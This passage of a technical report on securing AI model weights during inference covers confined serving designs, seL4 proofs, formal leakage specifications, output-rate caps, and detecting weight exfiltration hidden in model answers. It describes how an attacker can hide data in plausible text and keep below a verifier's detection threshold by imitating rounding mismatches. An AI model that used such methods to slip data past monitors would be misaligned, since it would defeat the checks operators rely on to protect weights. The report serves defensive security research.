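*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) gives clearer evidence for the confinement argument, on a still smaller device. It reports cutting the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The count stays at 1,523 whichever inference library the device uses, because the library is no longer trusted.

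### A monitor for data-centre GPUs

Shi and colleagues' system, GIFT, applies part of this approach to data-centre GPUs. An inference engine's CPU code mostly schedules work and moves data, and it can do both without reading the data. GIFT therefore runs the inference engine vLLM outside the protected area, where it handles only ciphertext. A monitor written in 5,600 lines of Rust has sole control of the GPUs. It loads the weights, decrypts users' prompts, runs approved GPU programs at vLLM's request and encrypts the results.

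Approving GPU programs does not stop an attacker from misusing them. Shi and colleagues used a known flaw to take over an ordinary vLLM server and made it give a legitimate GPU program the wrong inputs. When two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting, both received a reply addressed to Alice. An attacker could try the same method on weights, using a harmless copying program to copy them into an answer. GIFT's monitor tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory and blocks operations that would mix users' data.

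GIFT was built to isolate users from one another, and protecting weights requires a different rule. Every legitimate answer depends on the weights, so a monitor that blocked all data derived from them would block every answer. The figure of 5,600 lines also probably understates the amount of trusted code. It covers only the monitor's own code, and a program that controls NVIDIA GPUs presumably also needs NVIDIA's driver and an operating system.

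### Why protecting only part of a model failed

Before GPUs had their own confidential mode, researchers looked for ways to protect weights while using an ordinary GPU. Running the whole model inside a processor's enclave was too slow. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working demonstration on Intel processors that was not ready for deployment, partly because of its speed. Computing directly on encrypted data is even slower. *OpenPcc* cites a system that runs at about 0.2 tokens per second.

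As a compromise, designers scrambled the weights, gave them to the untrusted GPU and kept the secrets needed to unscramble them in the enclave. For each calculation, the enclave adds random noise to the data, sends it to the GPU for the heavy multiplication, and subtracts the noise's effect from the result. But calculating the effect of fresh noise takes the enclave as much work as doing the multiplication itself. Designers therefore prepared a small set of noise patterns in advance and mixed them in new proportions each time.

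*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this shortcut breaks the protection. Mixtures of a few fixed patterns are not truly random, so someone who watches enough of the GPU's traffic can separate the noise from the data and work out the secrets. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in about six minutes, and it also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters.

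Saini and colleagues assumed that the enclave was perfect. A proof that its code followed the protocol would not have helped, because the protocol was insecure. Using fresh noise would fix the flaw but is too slow for large models, so a developer has to include the accelerator in the protected area.

### Size and speed compared

The table compares three designs for an inference server. The line counts include the full source of each program, so they overstate how much code a server runs. They exclude closed software and the key-release service.

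| Design | Software trusted with the weights' secrecy | Approximate lines | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Linux, hypervisor, GPU driver, CUDA, cryptography, framework, engine | 36 million | None (baseline) |
| Confidential virtual machine | The same, without the host's hypervisor and its copy of Linux, but with the processor maker's enclave firmware | 35 million | 1–3% for well-configured inference on Blackwell |
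| Confined inference | Small hypervisor, loader, output gate, cryptography | 20,000–50,000 (est.) | None published for weight protection; 4–10.7% for GIFT |

The confidential virtual machine barely reduces the amount of trusted code, because it removes one copy of Linux and keeps another. Its main benefit is that it excludes the host.

The lower estimate for confined inference is the sum of ASGARD's 14,200-line hypervisor and GIFT's 5,600-line monitor. The upper estimate also allows for cryptography, attestation and the extra code needed to manage several large GPUs. All three designs also depend on NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware.

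The Blackwell figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company and tested a single server. They found that confidential mode caused almost no slowdown in the GPU's arithmetic but did slow communication. Sending a command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and encryption reduced the speed of NVLink transfers by about 10–18%.

Software can avoid most of the command overhead by recording a long sequence of GPU commands and replaying it as one. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. SGLang, another open-source inference engine, initially ran 34–39% slower on one GPU because it waited for an encrypted copy after every token. Moving that copy to the background, along with other patches, reduced the slowdown to around 1% in most tests.

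NVLink encryption is harder to avoid. One large model ran about 3% slower on eight GPUs and 1.5% slower on four, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed. The slowdown is largest for short answers, because reading the prompt takes a lot of traffic between GPUs. In one series of tests, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

Loading is also slower, at 3.5 GB per second instead of 51.6 in one test. At those speeds, copying 100 GB of weights to a GPU takes about 29 seconds instead of two, which hardly matters for a server that loads a model once and keeps it in memory.

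Confinement also adds overhead. GIFT reduced throughput by at most 5% without confidential hardware and by up to 7% with it. The largest reduction, 10.7%, came with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, because this requires more communication between the processor and the GPU.

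## What would a proof that weights stay secret have to say?

Proving that a server keeps its weights secret first requires writing that claim as a formula. The usual starting point is noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret. An inference server cannot have this property, because its answers depend on the weights. Its specification therefore has to allow some leakage and limit the amount.

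### Two runs that look the same

Noninterference compares two runs of one system. The outside input and the random choices are the same in both, and only the secret differs. If an observer can tell the runs apart, some information about the secret has reached him. Write V(w, x, r) for everything he sees when the weights are w, the outside input is x and the random choices are r. The system satisfies noninterference if

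V(w, x, r) = V(w′, x, r) for all w, w′, x and r.

Lecture slides by Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, trace the idea to Cohen's work in 1976. Cohen called an output strongly dependent on an input if changing that input alone could change the output. Under this definition, a system is secure if certain dependencies are absent.

A program can fail this test without copying the secret. If it prints "yes" for an even secret and "no" for an odd one, it reveals one bit, and it fails because its output differs between runs with the secrets 4 and 5.

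The strength of the theorem depends on what V includes. For example, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 proof, acknowledges that its confidentiality theorem does not cover timing. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the noninterference specifications of a range of verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make their security implications harder to understand. Two products that both claim "proved noninterference" may therefore offer different protection.

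An implementation proved functionally correct can also leak weights. Suppose the output gate pads every message to a fixed length, and its specification permits any padding. An implementation could fill the space with leftover memory that contains weights and still meet the specification. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that, in general, engineers can preserve a design's safety properties as they refine it step by step, but tend to lose its security properties. Athalye (2024), a doctoral thesis, develops a theory called information-preserving refinement that covers leakage as well as correctness. For the gate, the simple fix is to specify the padding exactly, for instance as zeros.

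### Why an inference server fails the test

Noninterference would require a server to give the same answers whatever model it ran, which would make the server useless. Any working server violates it, because replacing the model's weights with zeros would change the server's answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

A system that releases only ciphertext can do much better. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, Tan, Fisseha and colleagues verified a small hardware unit that decrypts numbers, computes with them and releases only the encrypted result. They proved by hand that no program using the unit's instructions can leak the data, then used a commercial tool to check hardware designs against the proof's requirements. The tool passed the correct designs and caught the flawed ones. The proof assumes that nobody can learn anything from a ciphertext without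 the key, so it doesn't require runs with different secrets to produce the same ciphertexts.

That unit protects data belonging to the person who will eventually decrypt the results. In an AI service, the developer owns the secret, but the customer, who may be the thief, reads the results. The relaxed form of noninterference therefore suits storing weights and exporting training checkpoints, but not serving answers.

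### Making an exception for answers

Declassification is the deliberate, limited release of information derived from a secret. A declassification policy for a model could permit its honest answers and nothing else. If A(w, x, r) is the answer that the correct computation produces, the policy is:

if A(w, x, r) = A(w′, x, r), then V(w, x, r) = V(w′, x, r).

An observer then learns nothing about the weights beyond what the honest answers reveal. This guarantee is close to what a developer wants, but it is very hard to prove because the proof would have to show that the server computes A. That means verifying the inference engine, the framework and the GPU software, which is the work confinement was meant to avoid.

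A second kind of policy restricts the route that information takes, whatever its content. Weights may influence the gate, and the gate may influence the network, but weights may not influence the network directly. Computer scientists call this intransitive noninterference, because permission for both steps does not imply permission to bypass the gate. The original definition of noninterference requires that an observer see no change when the secret part's actions are deleted from a run. It cannot express this policy, because deleting those actions changes what the gate sends. Later definitions delete only the actions that the gate had no chance to pass on. Researchers have found flaws in some of these definitions, so a developer should check which one a proof uses.

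A route policy works with any inference software, however buggy, but it would also permit the gate to forward a complete copy of the weights. The specification therefore also needs to limit how much information the gate can send. If an observer could see at most N different things, the observer learns at most log₂ N bits. For example, a message chosen from eight possibilities carries at most three bits, and a message of B bits carries at most B.

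### A candidate specification

A specification for a serving system can combine the route with the quantity. It has to name the following:

- The observer is everyone outside the protected machines, including customers, the host's administrators and anyone with access to the network or the disks. V is everything they see, with each ciphertext they cannot decrypt represented only by its length.
- The secrets are the weights w and the key k that decrypts them.
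- The permitted channel is the output gate. G is the sequence of messages it releases, including their lengths and timing.
- The bound is B bits over T seconds.

V and G also depend on the outside input x, the random choices r and the inference software e. The input x includes the observer's plan for reacting to earlier answers. With dots for the values that stay the same, the conditions are:

1. If G(w, …) = G(w′, …), then V(w, …) = V(w′, …). In words, the weights affect what the observer sees only through the gate.
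2. As w ranges over all possible weights, G(w, …) takes at most 2^B different values over T seconds.
3. V(k, …) = V(k′, …). In words, the key affects nothing that the observer sees.

All of them must hold for every w, w′, k, k′, x, r and e. Quantifying over every e expresses confinement, because the proof then covers even an engine the attacker wrote.

The third condition is necessary because a limit in bits protects only large secrets. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 16 tokens. If the engine could read the key, it could leak the key in one short answer, and anyone who had that answer and a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt the whole model. The loader must therefore keep the key where the engine cannot reach it.

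The first two conditions together mean that V can take at most 2^B values as the weights vary. This limits how much an observer's chance of guessing the weights can improve. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a security game. The attacker controls the inference server and has to send n random bits, which stand for the weights, to an accomplice. If the defender accepts at most 2^B different responses, the accomplice recovers the bits with probability at most 2^B/2^n, which is less than one in 10³⁰ when n exceeds B by 100.

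As with the toy gate, the specification must also require the release of valid answers within the limit. But seL4's guide to its proofs warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Developers use "secret" to mean that nobody obtains a useful copy, and no formula above mentions usefulness.

### How long a copy would take

A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights. If the service produces 100,000 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so the gate releases at most 1.7 million bits a second. For a T of one day, B is about 1.5 × 10¹¹.

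A thief who received every answer and used every bit of it to carry weight data would need about 54 days to copy all the weights. Customers would get gibberish during that time, so he would more likely hide the data in plausible text. At one hidden bit per token, the copy would take about two and a half years.

These times are lower bounds only for an uncompressed copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) studies compression for a thief, who cares less than a normal user about how soon he can run the model again. The method replaces groups of weights with entries from a small codebook. This damages the model, and the thief repairs it with further training after the theft.

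They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained it on a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of its original training. The resulting model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy. The table applies their compression to the example.

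| Size of the copy | Thief uses the whole channel | Thief hides one bit per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 54 days | 2.5 years |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 8 days | 133 days |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 16 hours | 12 days |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter and still reconstructed weights close to the originals, but they did not test whether the reconstructed model worked. Their results were also much worse for Qwen2-7B than for the smaller model. Qwen2-7B's MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though they gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training. Nobody knows how small a useful copy of a frontier model can be, and a proof about the gate cannot establish this.

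A thief who hides weights in the model's answers also has to receive those answers. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief runs up to 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can hide data in a tenth of the output. They also assume a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters. Their formula gives 6,000 days to steal an uncompressed copy and 188 days to steal one compressed 32-fold. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%. The 0.1% is a guess, and 32-fold compression would noticeably damage the model.

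The type of output matters even more than compression. If each account also receives one image a day, the uncompressed copy takes 118 days. Adding half an hour each of audio and video reduces that to less than four hours. A developer who wants a meaningful bound should therefore put the gate around the language model alone and generate images and video on other machines.

### Narrowing the channel

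Upload limits are attractive because a device that counts bits is much simpler than one that interprets text. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that caps outbound traffic from the area holding the weights. In their draft, they leave the exact limits open and assume that the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. In a post summarising the work on verification, Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose.

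In the example, a developer who wants stealing the 1.15-bit copy to take at least a year must limit the gate to about 36,000 bits a second. That is 0.36 bits per token, far below the 17 that a simple encoding needs. The limit must apply to the combined output of all sites that serve the model, since a thief who controls a hundred gates can take a different hundredth of the weights from each. If ten times as many customers brought ten times the traffic, the limit per token would have to fall to 0.036 bits.

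Compression can help the defender too. The gate can send a compressed answer to a less sensitive model outside, which expands it for the customer. In arithmetic coding, both sides use the outside model's predictions, and a predictable token takes much less than a bit to send. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the large model for a shorter version and encoding that. This is a large reduction, but still more than 0.36 bits per token.

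They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model attempts a problem and then asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected area. Claude Haiku asked the questions and Claude Opus answered them. Among the problems that Haiku had first failed and a larger model could solve, Haiku then solved 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. But some of that gain came from giving Haiku more time to think. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku solved 23.3% of the problems it had failed with Opus's answers, and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did better when it answered its own questions. Customers who pay for the large model would probably notice the difference, so this method can't replace ordinary answers yet.

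### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can further reduce hidden copying by checking the server's answers. A language model normally chooses each token at random from the likely candidates, but a number called the seed determines the random choices. If a trusted server repeats the computation with the same weights, prompt and seed, it should choose the same tokens. A compromised server that changes tokens to carry hidden data will produce mismatches.

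Honest servers produce a few mismatches as well. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding could change the choice for about 2% of tokens. Their verifier estimates how likely each token was under the recorded seed and accepts those that rounding could explain. If it would accept four tokens at some position, an attacker can hide at most two bits there. Adding these limits over a whole response gives the maximum an attacker could hide in it using any method the verifier accepts.

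On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, with a false-positive rate below 1%. This slows a theft at least 200-fold, so in the example the full copy would take about 30 years instead of 54 days, the 1.15-bit copy about four years, and the speculative 0.1-bit copy about four and a half months. However, they measured these limits on ordinary prompts, and an attacker could look for prompts that leave more choices open.

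Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass. The verifier can also check only a random sample, if the attacker cannot predict which answers it will choose. But this protection needs more trusted parts than the gate does. Rinberg and colleagues assume an honest verifier, a log that nobody can alter, and no side channels. The verifier also holds a second copy of the weights and runs a large inference program. A developer should therefore treat the proven cap as the guarantee and the check as an extra layer. If the verifier fails, the thief gains a factor of 200, but the cap still holds as long as the verifier has no other way to send data out.

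*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses when to raise the alarm, a question the earlier work had left open. On the four models tested, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. Raising the alarm at the first token that the earlier method labels "dangerous" caused a false alarm on almost every honest stream of 250 responses and missed one of the two attacks completely.

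Their method accumulates evidence instead. It first measures how often mismatches of different sizes occur while the server is known to be honest. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when unusual mismatches become more frequent and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving software stay as they were during the initial measurement, so an update may require a new measurement.

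The method caught an attacker who did not know the seed in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch, because he could make his changes look like rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught him in every trial when he hid 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produces about three times as many honest mismatches, it never caught him within 250 responses, even at 0.03 bits per token. Copying all the weights at that rate would take about 85 years in the example. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which is another reason to keep keys away from the engine.

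### What honest answers reveal

Comparing a model's output with a trusted server's cannot detect a leak that is part of the model's correct behaviour. If the model reveals its own weights when it runs as intended, the trusted server will produce the same output, so Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case.

An attacker can also calculate some weights from a model's correct answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through the public interface for less than $20. That layer converts a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores therefore follow a pattern whose complexity reveals the length of the list, and enough scores determine the layer itself, up to changes that don't affect the output. The length was 1,024 for ada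 and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the length for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

Attacks like this are easier when an interface also returns token probabilities. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report that Anthropic's main interface has no field for them, OpenAI does not list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and Google has deprecated its controls for them in Gemini 3. The bound in bits covers these attacks, because everything the attacker learns still passes through the gate. But a limit high enough to serve millions of customers can easily let an attacker extract a single layer.

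Other researchers have imitated a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained small models to mimic OpenAI's and Cohere's commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. The training needed only pairs of inputs and outputs from the public interface. *ModelShield* (2024), which proposes a watermark against such imitation, notes that interfaces returning only tokens are also vulnerable.

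No limit in bits can prevent this sort of distillation without also stopping customers, because the imitator doesn't need a copy of the weights. A billion tokens of answers contain at most 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 0.2% of the full copy in the example, and the service produces that much text in under three hours. A developer therefore has to look for distillation in the pattern of accounts and questions.

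## What does the seL4 proof establish, and would it fit an AI server?

Confinement depends on an isolation layer that lets the inference software send data only through the output gate. The seL4 microkernel is the best-verified candidate. Its proofs show that it isolates programs as its specification requires when running on one processor core. Those proofs are enough for a small machine that releases keys or limits output. An inference server also needs many cores, virtual machines and control over the GPUs' memory access, which the proofs cover only in part or not at all.

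### Capabilities and user-level drivers

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token, stored in kernel memory, that names one object (such as a page of memory, a thread or a communication channel) and lists what its holder may do with it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, and nearly every request to the kernel has to refer to one. If the inference engine has no capability for the network driver's memory or channels, and nobody passes it one, it cannot send the driver anything.

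Because drivers run outside the kernel, capabilities restrict them too. The network driver holds capabilities for its device's registers and a few shared buffers, so an attacker who takes it over gains access only to those. In Linux, the same driver would run in the kernel with access to all memory.

Microkit is a framework for building fixed systems on seL4. It reads a description of the components and their connections and assigns the capabilities once, at startup. This would suit an inference server, which runs the same few components for weeks.

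### From the specification to the machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification says. They assumed a correct compiler, and later work removed that assumption on some processors. The chain now has four levels:

1. The abstract specification describes what each system call does, but not how.
2. The executable design adds the data structures and algorithms.
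3. The C code implements the design in about 10,000 lines.
4. The binary is the compiled program that the processor runs.

Each link in the chain is a refinement proof, which shows that the upper level permits everything the lower level can do. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) reports more than a million lines of proof, about 100 for each line of C.

One system call shows what refinement involves. Suppose the inference engine has put an answer in memory that it shares with the gate, and calls `seL4_Signal` to wake the gate. The call acts on a notification, a small kernel object. Apart from one special case, the abstract specification describes three possibilities:

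- If the notification is idle, it becomes active and stores a number called a badge, which tells the receiver where the signal came from.
- If it is already active, the kernel merges the new badge with the stored one.
- If threads are waiting on it, the kernel takes the first one off the list, gives it the badge and lets it run.

In the specification, the waiting threads form a mathematical list. In the C code, they form a chain of pointers running through the threads' own records, and the notification stores only the addresses of the first and last. The proof defines a relation R(a, c), which holds when the C program's memory c correctly represents the specification's state a. For the list, this means that following the pointers visits the same threads in the same order. The theorem then has this form:

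if R(a, c) holds and the C code can go from c to c′, the specification allows a step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

Suppose a programmer forgot to clear the pointer to the first thread when the only waiting thread leaves the queue. The specification's list would be empty, but the pointer would still lead to a thread. R(a′, c′) would be false, so nobody could complete the proof. In an unverified kernel, an attacker might exploit this error once the kernel had reused that thread's memory.

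Because R holds again after every call, the result extends to any sequence of calls.

### What the security proofs add

Two further theorems were proved about the specification and also hold for the code. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, a form of noninterference, means that it cannot learn data without permission. Refinement can break noninterference, as the gate's padding example showed, so the seL4 team left no open choices in the specification that a program could observe.

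Both theorems depend on how the developer configures the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule. A developer who put the engine and the network driver in the same domain would get no guarantee of confidentiality between them.

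The confidentiality theorem works with a policy that lists which domains may influence which others, so a developer could require data from the engine to pass through the gate. This would satisfy most of the first condition in the candidate specification. The policy would not limit how much the gate sends, or stop a faulty loader from giving the engine the key along with the weights. Those conditions need separate proofs about the gate and the loader.

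### The state of the proofs in 2026

Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced in August that it had proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors, where it had already proved functional correctness and integrity. In June, it completed the functional correctness proof of seL4's mixed-criticality configuration on 64-bit RISC-V. This configuration lets a developer limit each program's processor time so a less important program cannot starve a critical one. Proofcraft is now adapting that proof to 64-bit Arm.

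| Configuration | Functional correctness | Compiled binary | Integrity and confidentiality | Virtual machines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a variant with functional correctness alone |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, without the fast path | No | No | No |

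The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages. Most servers with eight GPUs use x86 processors, for which seL4 has the weakest set of proofs. NVIDIA also sells AI systems built around its own 64-bit Arm processor, which would be a better match. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA board for embedded devices, as the verified 64-bit Arm platform.

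Version 15, released in March, made domains more practical. Developers previously had to compile one fixed schedule into the kernel, so each domain's time slices couldn't change while the system ran. They can now load several schedules and switch between them. A server could use long slices while its virtual machines start and short ones while it answers requests. Each schedule is still fixed, though, so a domain's time slice is wasted when it has nothing to do.

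### The assumptions, applied to a server with eight GPUs

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. Each would be harder to meet on an AI server than on an embedded board.

- The kernel's assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines for Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. A server that runs virtual machines needs more, to switch between guests.
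- The hardware matches the formal model, and nobody has tampered with it. A server's management controller makes this harder to guarantee.
- The kernel handles caches and address translation properly. A processor keeps copies of recent address translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the kernel withdraws a page of memory on a many-core server, it must make every core discard its old copy, or a program could go on reading the page.
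- The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct starting state. This code is about 1,200 lines long. On x86, it expects the processor to start in an older mode than the one in which modern server firmware leaves it. On Arm, seL4 fixes its map of memory at compile time, but server firmware supplies the map only at startup.
- Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself runs. The verifiers worked out what this requires and proved it, but the proof assistant could not check that they had thought of everything. Several cores would add requirements, because one could change memory while another was using it.
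- No device misuses DMA. GPUs, network cards and fast disks all use it. If an attacker could direct a GPU to overwrite the kernel, none of the theorems would hold.
- Nothing leaks through timing. This assumption affects only the confidentiality theorem, and preventing such leaks requires help from the processor.

Lewis adds that the proofs apply "only when running on a single core". On x86 and 64-bit Arm, the developer also has to trust the compiler, because no proof covers the binary.

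The seL4 proofs assume that the kernel handles caches and switches between virtual machines correctly, so a verified configuration can still have bugs in either area. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two bugs that affected verified configurations. One was a cache-handling fault that let some programs crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm. The release also fixed an Arm bug in which the kernel mishandled a register when switching between virtual machines, so one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read.

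### One kernel for each core

A server with eight GPUs typically has more than 100 processor cores. Inference could not run well on a single core, since vLLM alone starts a worker process for each GPU.

seL4 already has a multicore version, in which all the cores share one kernel and a lock admits them one at a time. No proof covers it. The lock is also slow compared with the kernel's very short operations. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports that it can add around 50% to the cost of critical ones.

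The existing proof treats each kernel operation as one uninterrupted step. With several cores, a program on one core can change memory while the kernel works on another, and two cores can run kernel code at once. A static multikernel mostly avoids the second problem by giving each core its own copy of seL4, with separate memory and data structures. Programs on different cores communicate through shared memory and interrupts.

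Running a verified kernel on each core does not by itself produce a verified system, because one copy might overwrite another's data. In Lewis's plan, the verifiers first check the new code as if it ran on one core, which they had done by 2024. They then prove that the copies stay within their own resources, and finally redo the functional correctness proof in a framework that allows for interference from other cores. In April 2026 Proofcraft reported progress on extending the proofs, but it has not announced a finished proof.

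Mcleod, in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, expected a multikernel to be verified significantly sooner than a shared kernel, and thought the multikernel's restrictions might matter less for systems with a fixed set of components. An inference server is such a system, but the Linux guest running the engine would probably have to span many cores, and therefore many kernels, and the virtual machine software would have to coordinate those kernels.

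Riverside Research, an American non-profit, has a prototype that avoids this by running one kernel on one core and forwarding system calls to it from the others. The prototype runs on x86, but its developers have only a preliminary idea of how to prove it correct.

### Linux and the GPU driver as a guest

NVIDIA provides its data-centre driver and CUDA for Linux and Windows, not for seL4. A developer would therefore run Linux, the driver and the inference engine together in a virtual machine. A virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program outside the kernel, would imitate the devices Linux needs. Linux would have full control inside its virtual machine but no special privileges over seL4. UNSW's researchers have used this basic method to boot both Windows and desktop Linux on seL4 on x86.

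To run at full speed, the guest needs direct control of the GPUs, including their DMA. An IOMMU has to restrict each GPU to the guest's memory, and one wrong entry in its tables could expose the gate's memory or the kernel's. seL4 has code for controlling an IOMMU on x86, but no verified configuration covers IOMMUs. UNSW is still working on what it calls a clean model for IOMMU support.

The x86 virtualisation code is also unverified, and it had a serious flaw that was in released code for two years, from version 13 until version 16 fixed it. A malicious guest could make the kernel run code of its choosing with full privileges, but only with the help of a malicious virtual machine monitor. An attacker who controlled Linux could try to get that help by breaking into the monitor, which is a larger program and also unverified.

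On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft's security proofs cover virtual processors. This required new proof techniques because some of a guest's data stays in the processor's registers after the kernel switches to another program.

### The gap between the kernel and the programs above it

A verified gate has to rely on seL4's system calls. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet proved that these calls do what the reference manual says. The kernel's code matches the abstract specification, but that specification describes the kernel's internal operations. A program's author needs a simpler statement of the form "if one condition holds before the call, another holds afterwards", which is called a Hoare triple.

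For example, the toy gate might call `seL4_Recv` to wait for the engine's next answer. The gate's proof would assume that the call returns only when a signal has arrived, that the badge identifies the sender, and that `sent`, the count of bytes already released, has not changed. In *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024) used automated methods to prove the Microkit library correct, relying on assumptions of this kind about the kernel.

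Proving properties of `seL4_Recv` is difficult because the call may have to wait for another program. The kernel then suspends the gate and handles any number of unrelated calls and interrupts until some program signals the gate. A proof must combine the first call, the last one and every possible sequence of calls and interrupts between them. According to Sison, no published operating system verification had done this for a call that waits on another program.

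His group at UNSW has proved some of the necessary facts, including that receiving a signal leaves most of the relevant kernel state unchanged. In July 2026, he described the proofs as almost complete for a few important cases. There is not yet one continuous proof from the gate down to the C code, though this gap doesn't reflect a known bug. The integrity theorem already rules out another program changing `sent` without permission.

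### Releasing keys and limiting output

A key-release service suits seL4 well because it needs only one core and neither a GPU nor Linux. The developer can choose a processor based on which seL4 proofs are available for it, rather than on its speed. On 64-bit RISC-V, for example, the proofs cover the compiled binary.

Such a machine still needs a network connection, and most network cards use DMA. The developer could verify the driver or choose a simpler device. Galois, a verification company, has verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C for use with seL4, though it replaced the system calls with simplified stand-ins. The service would also need verified cryptography and policy code, because a correct kernel cannot stop a faulty program from giving its own key to the wrong server.

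An output gate is only slightly more demanding. In the earlier example, the service produced at most 1.7 million bits of text a second, a small load for one core. The nearest existing system is a firewall that UNSW's group built on seL4, with each module in its own address space. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) calls it a proof of concept with very limited functionality. A group at the Institute for Defense Analyses used seL4 to let a user work with a display from a separate security domain. A small broker is the only software with access to both domains.

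If the gate runs on its own machine, the inference server does not need seL4. The developer can connect the server's only network cable to the gate, disconnect the management controller, and treat everything on the server as potentially malicious. This physical arrangement replaces the isolation layer. To keep the decryption key off the server, the gate's machine could decrypt the weights and send them over the cable. Sending a terabyte would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, if the machine could decrypt that fast.

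This arrangement requires good physical security, because the weights cross the cable and sit in the server's memory unencrypted. It also works only for a developer that controls the building. A model spread over several servers would need a private network behind the gate, with no other connection to the outside.

### Hosting the inference itself

The case against running inference on seL4 is that the proofs would not apply to the system the developer used. An x86 server with eight GPUs would need multicore support, virtual machines and an IOMMU, and no current proof covers any of these on x86. The boot code would also need changes. On an Arm server, the proofs would cover the virtual processors, but not the other cores or the GPUs' memory access.

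An unverified seL4 would still be much smaller than the Linux host it replaced, even with the monitor and drivers. The seL4 Foundation says its unverified configurations have fewer defects than normal software, though not zero. A developer might reasonably choose it for those reasons, but would be relying on its small size and careful engineering instead of a proof.

There is also little experience with seL4 on servers. Zhu describes its use there as "underexplored", and his project, Carrels, tests whether it can run many small, short-lived services. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Neutrality, a European company, is building a cloud platform called Atoll on seL4, with proved isolation between customers on commodity hardware. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, is replacing Linux with seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine. Its version boots on AMD's confidential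 computing hardware, and the team was still adding attestation in September. This system could eventually host a loader or a key service on a rented server, but the GPU driver would still need Linux.

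## Can hypervisors and enclave firmware be verified too?

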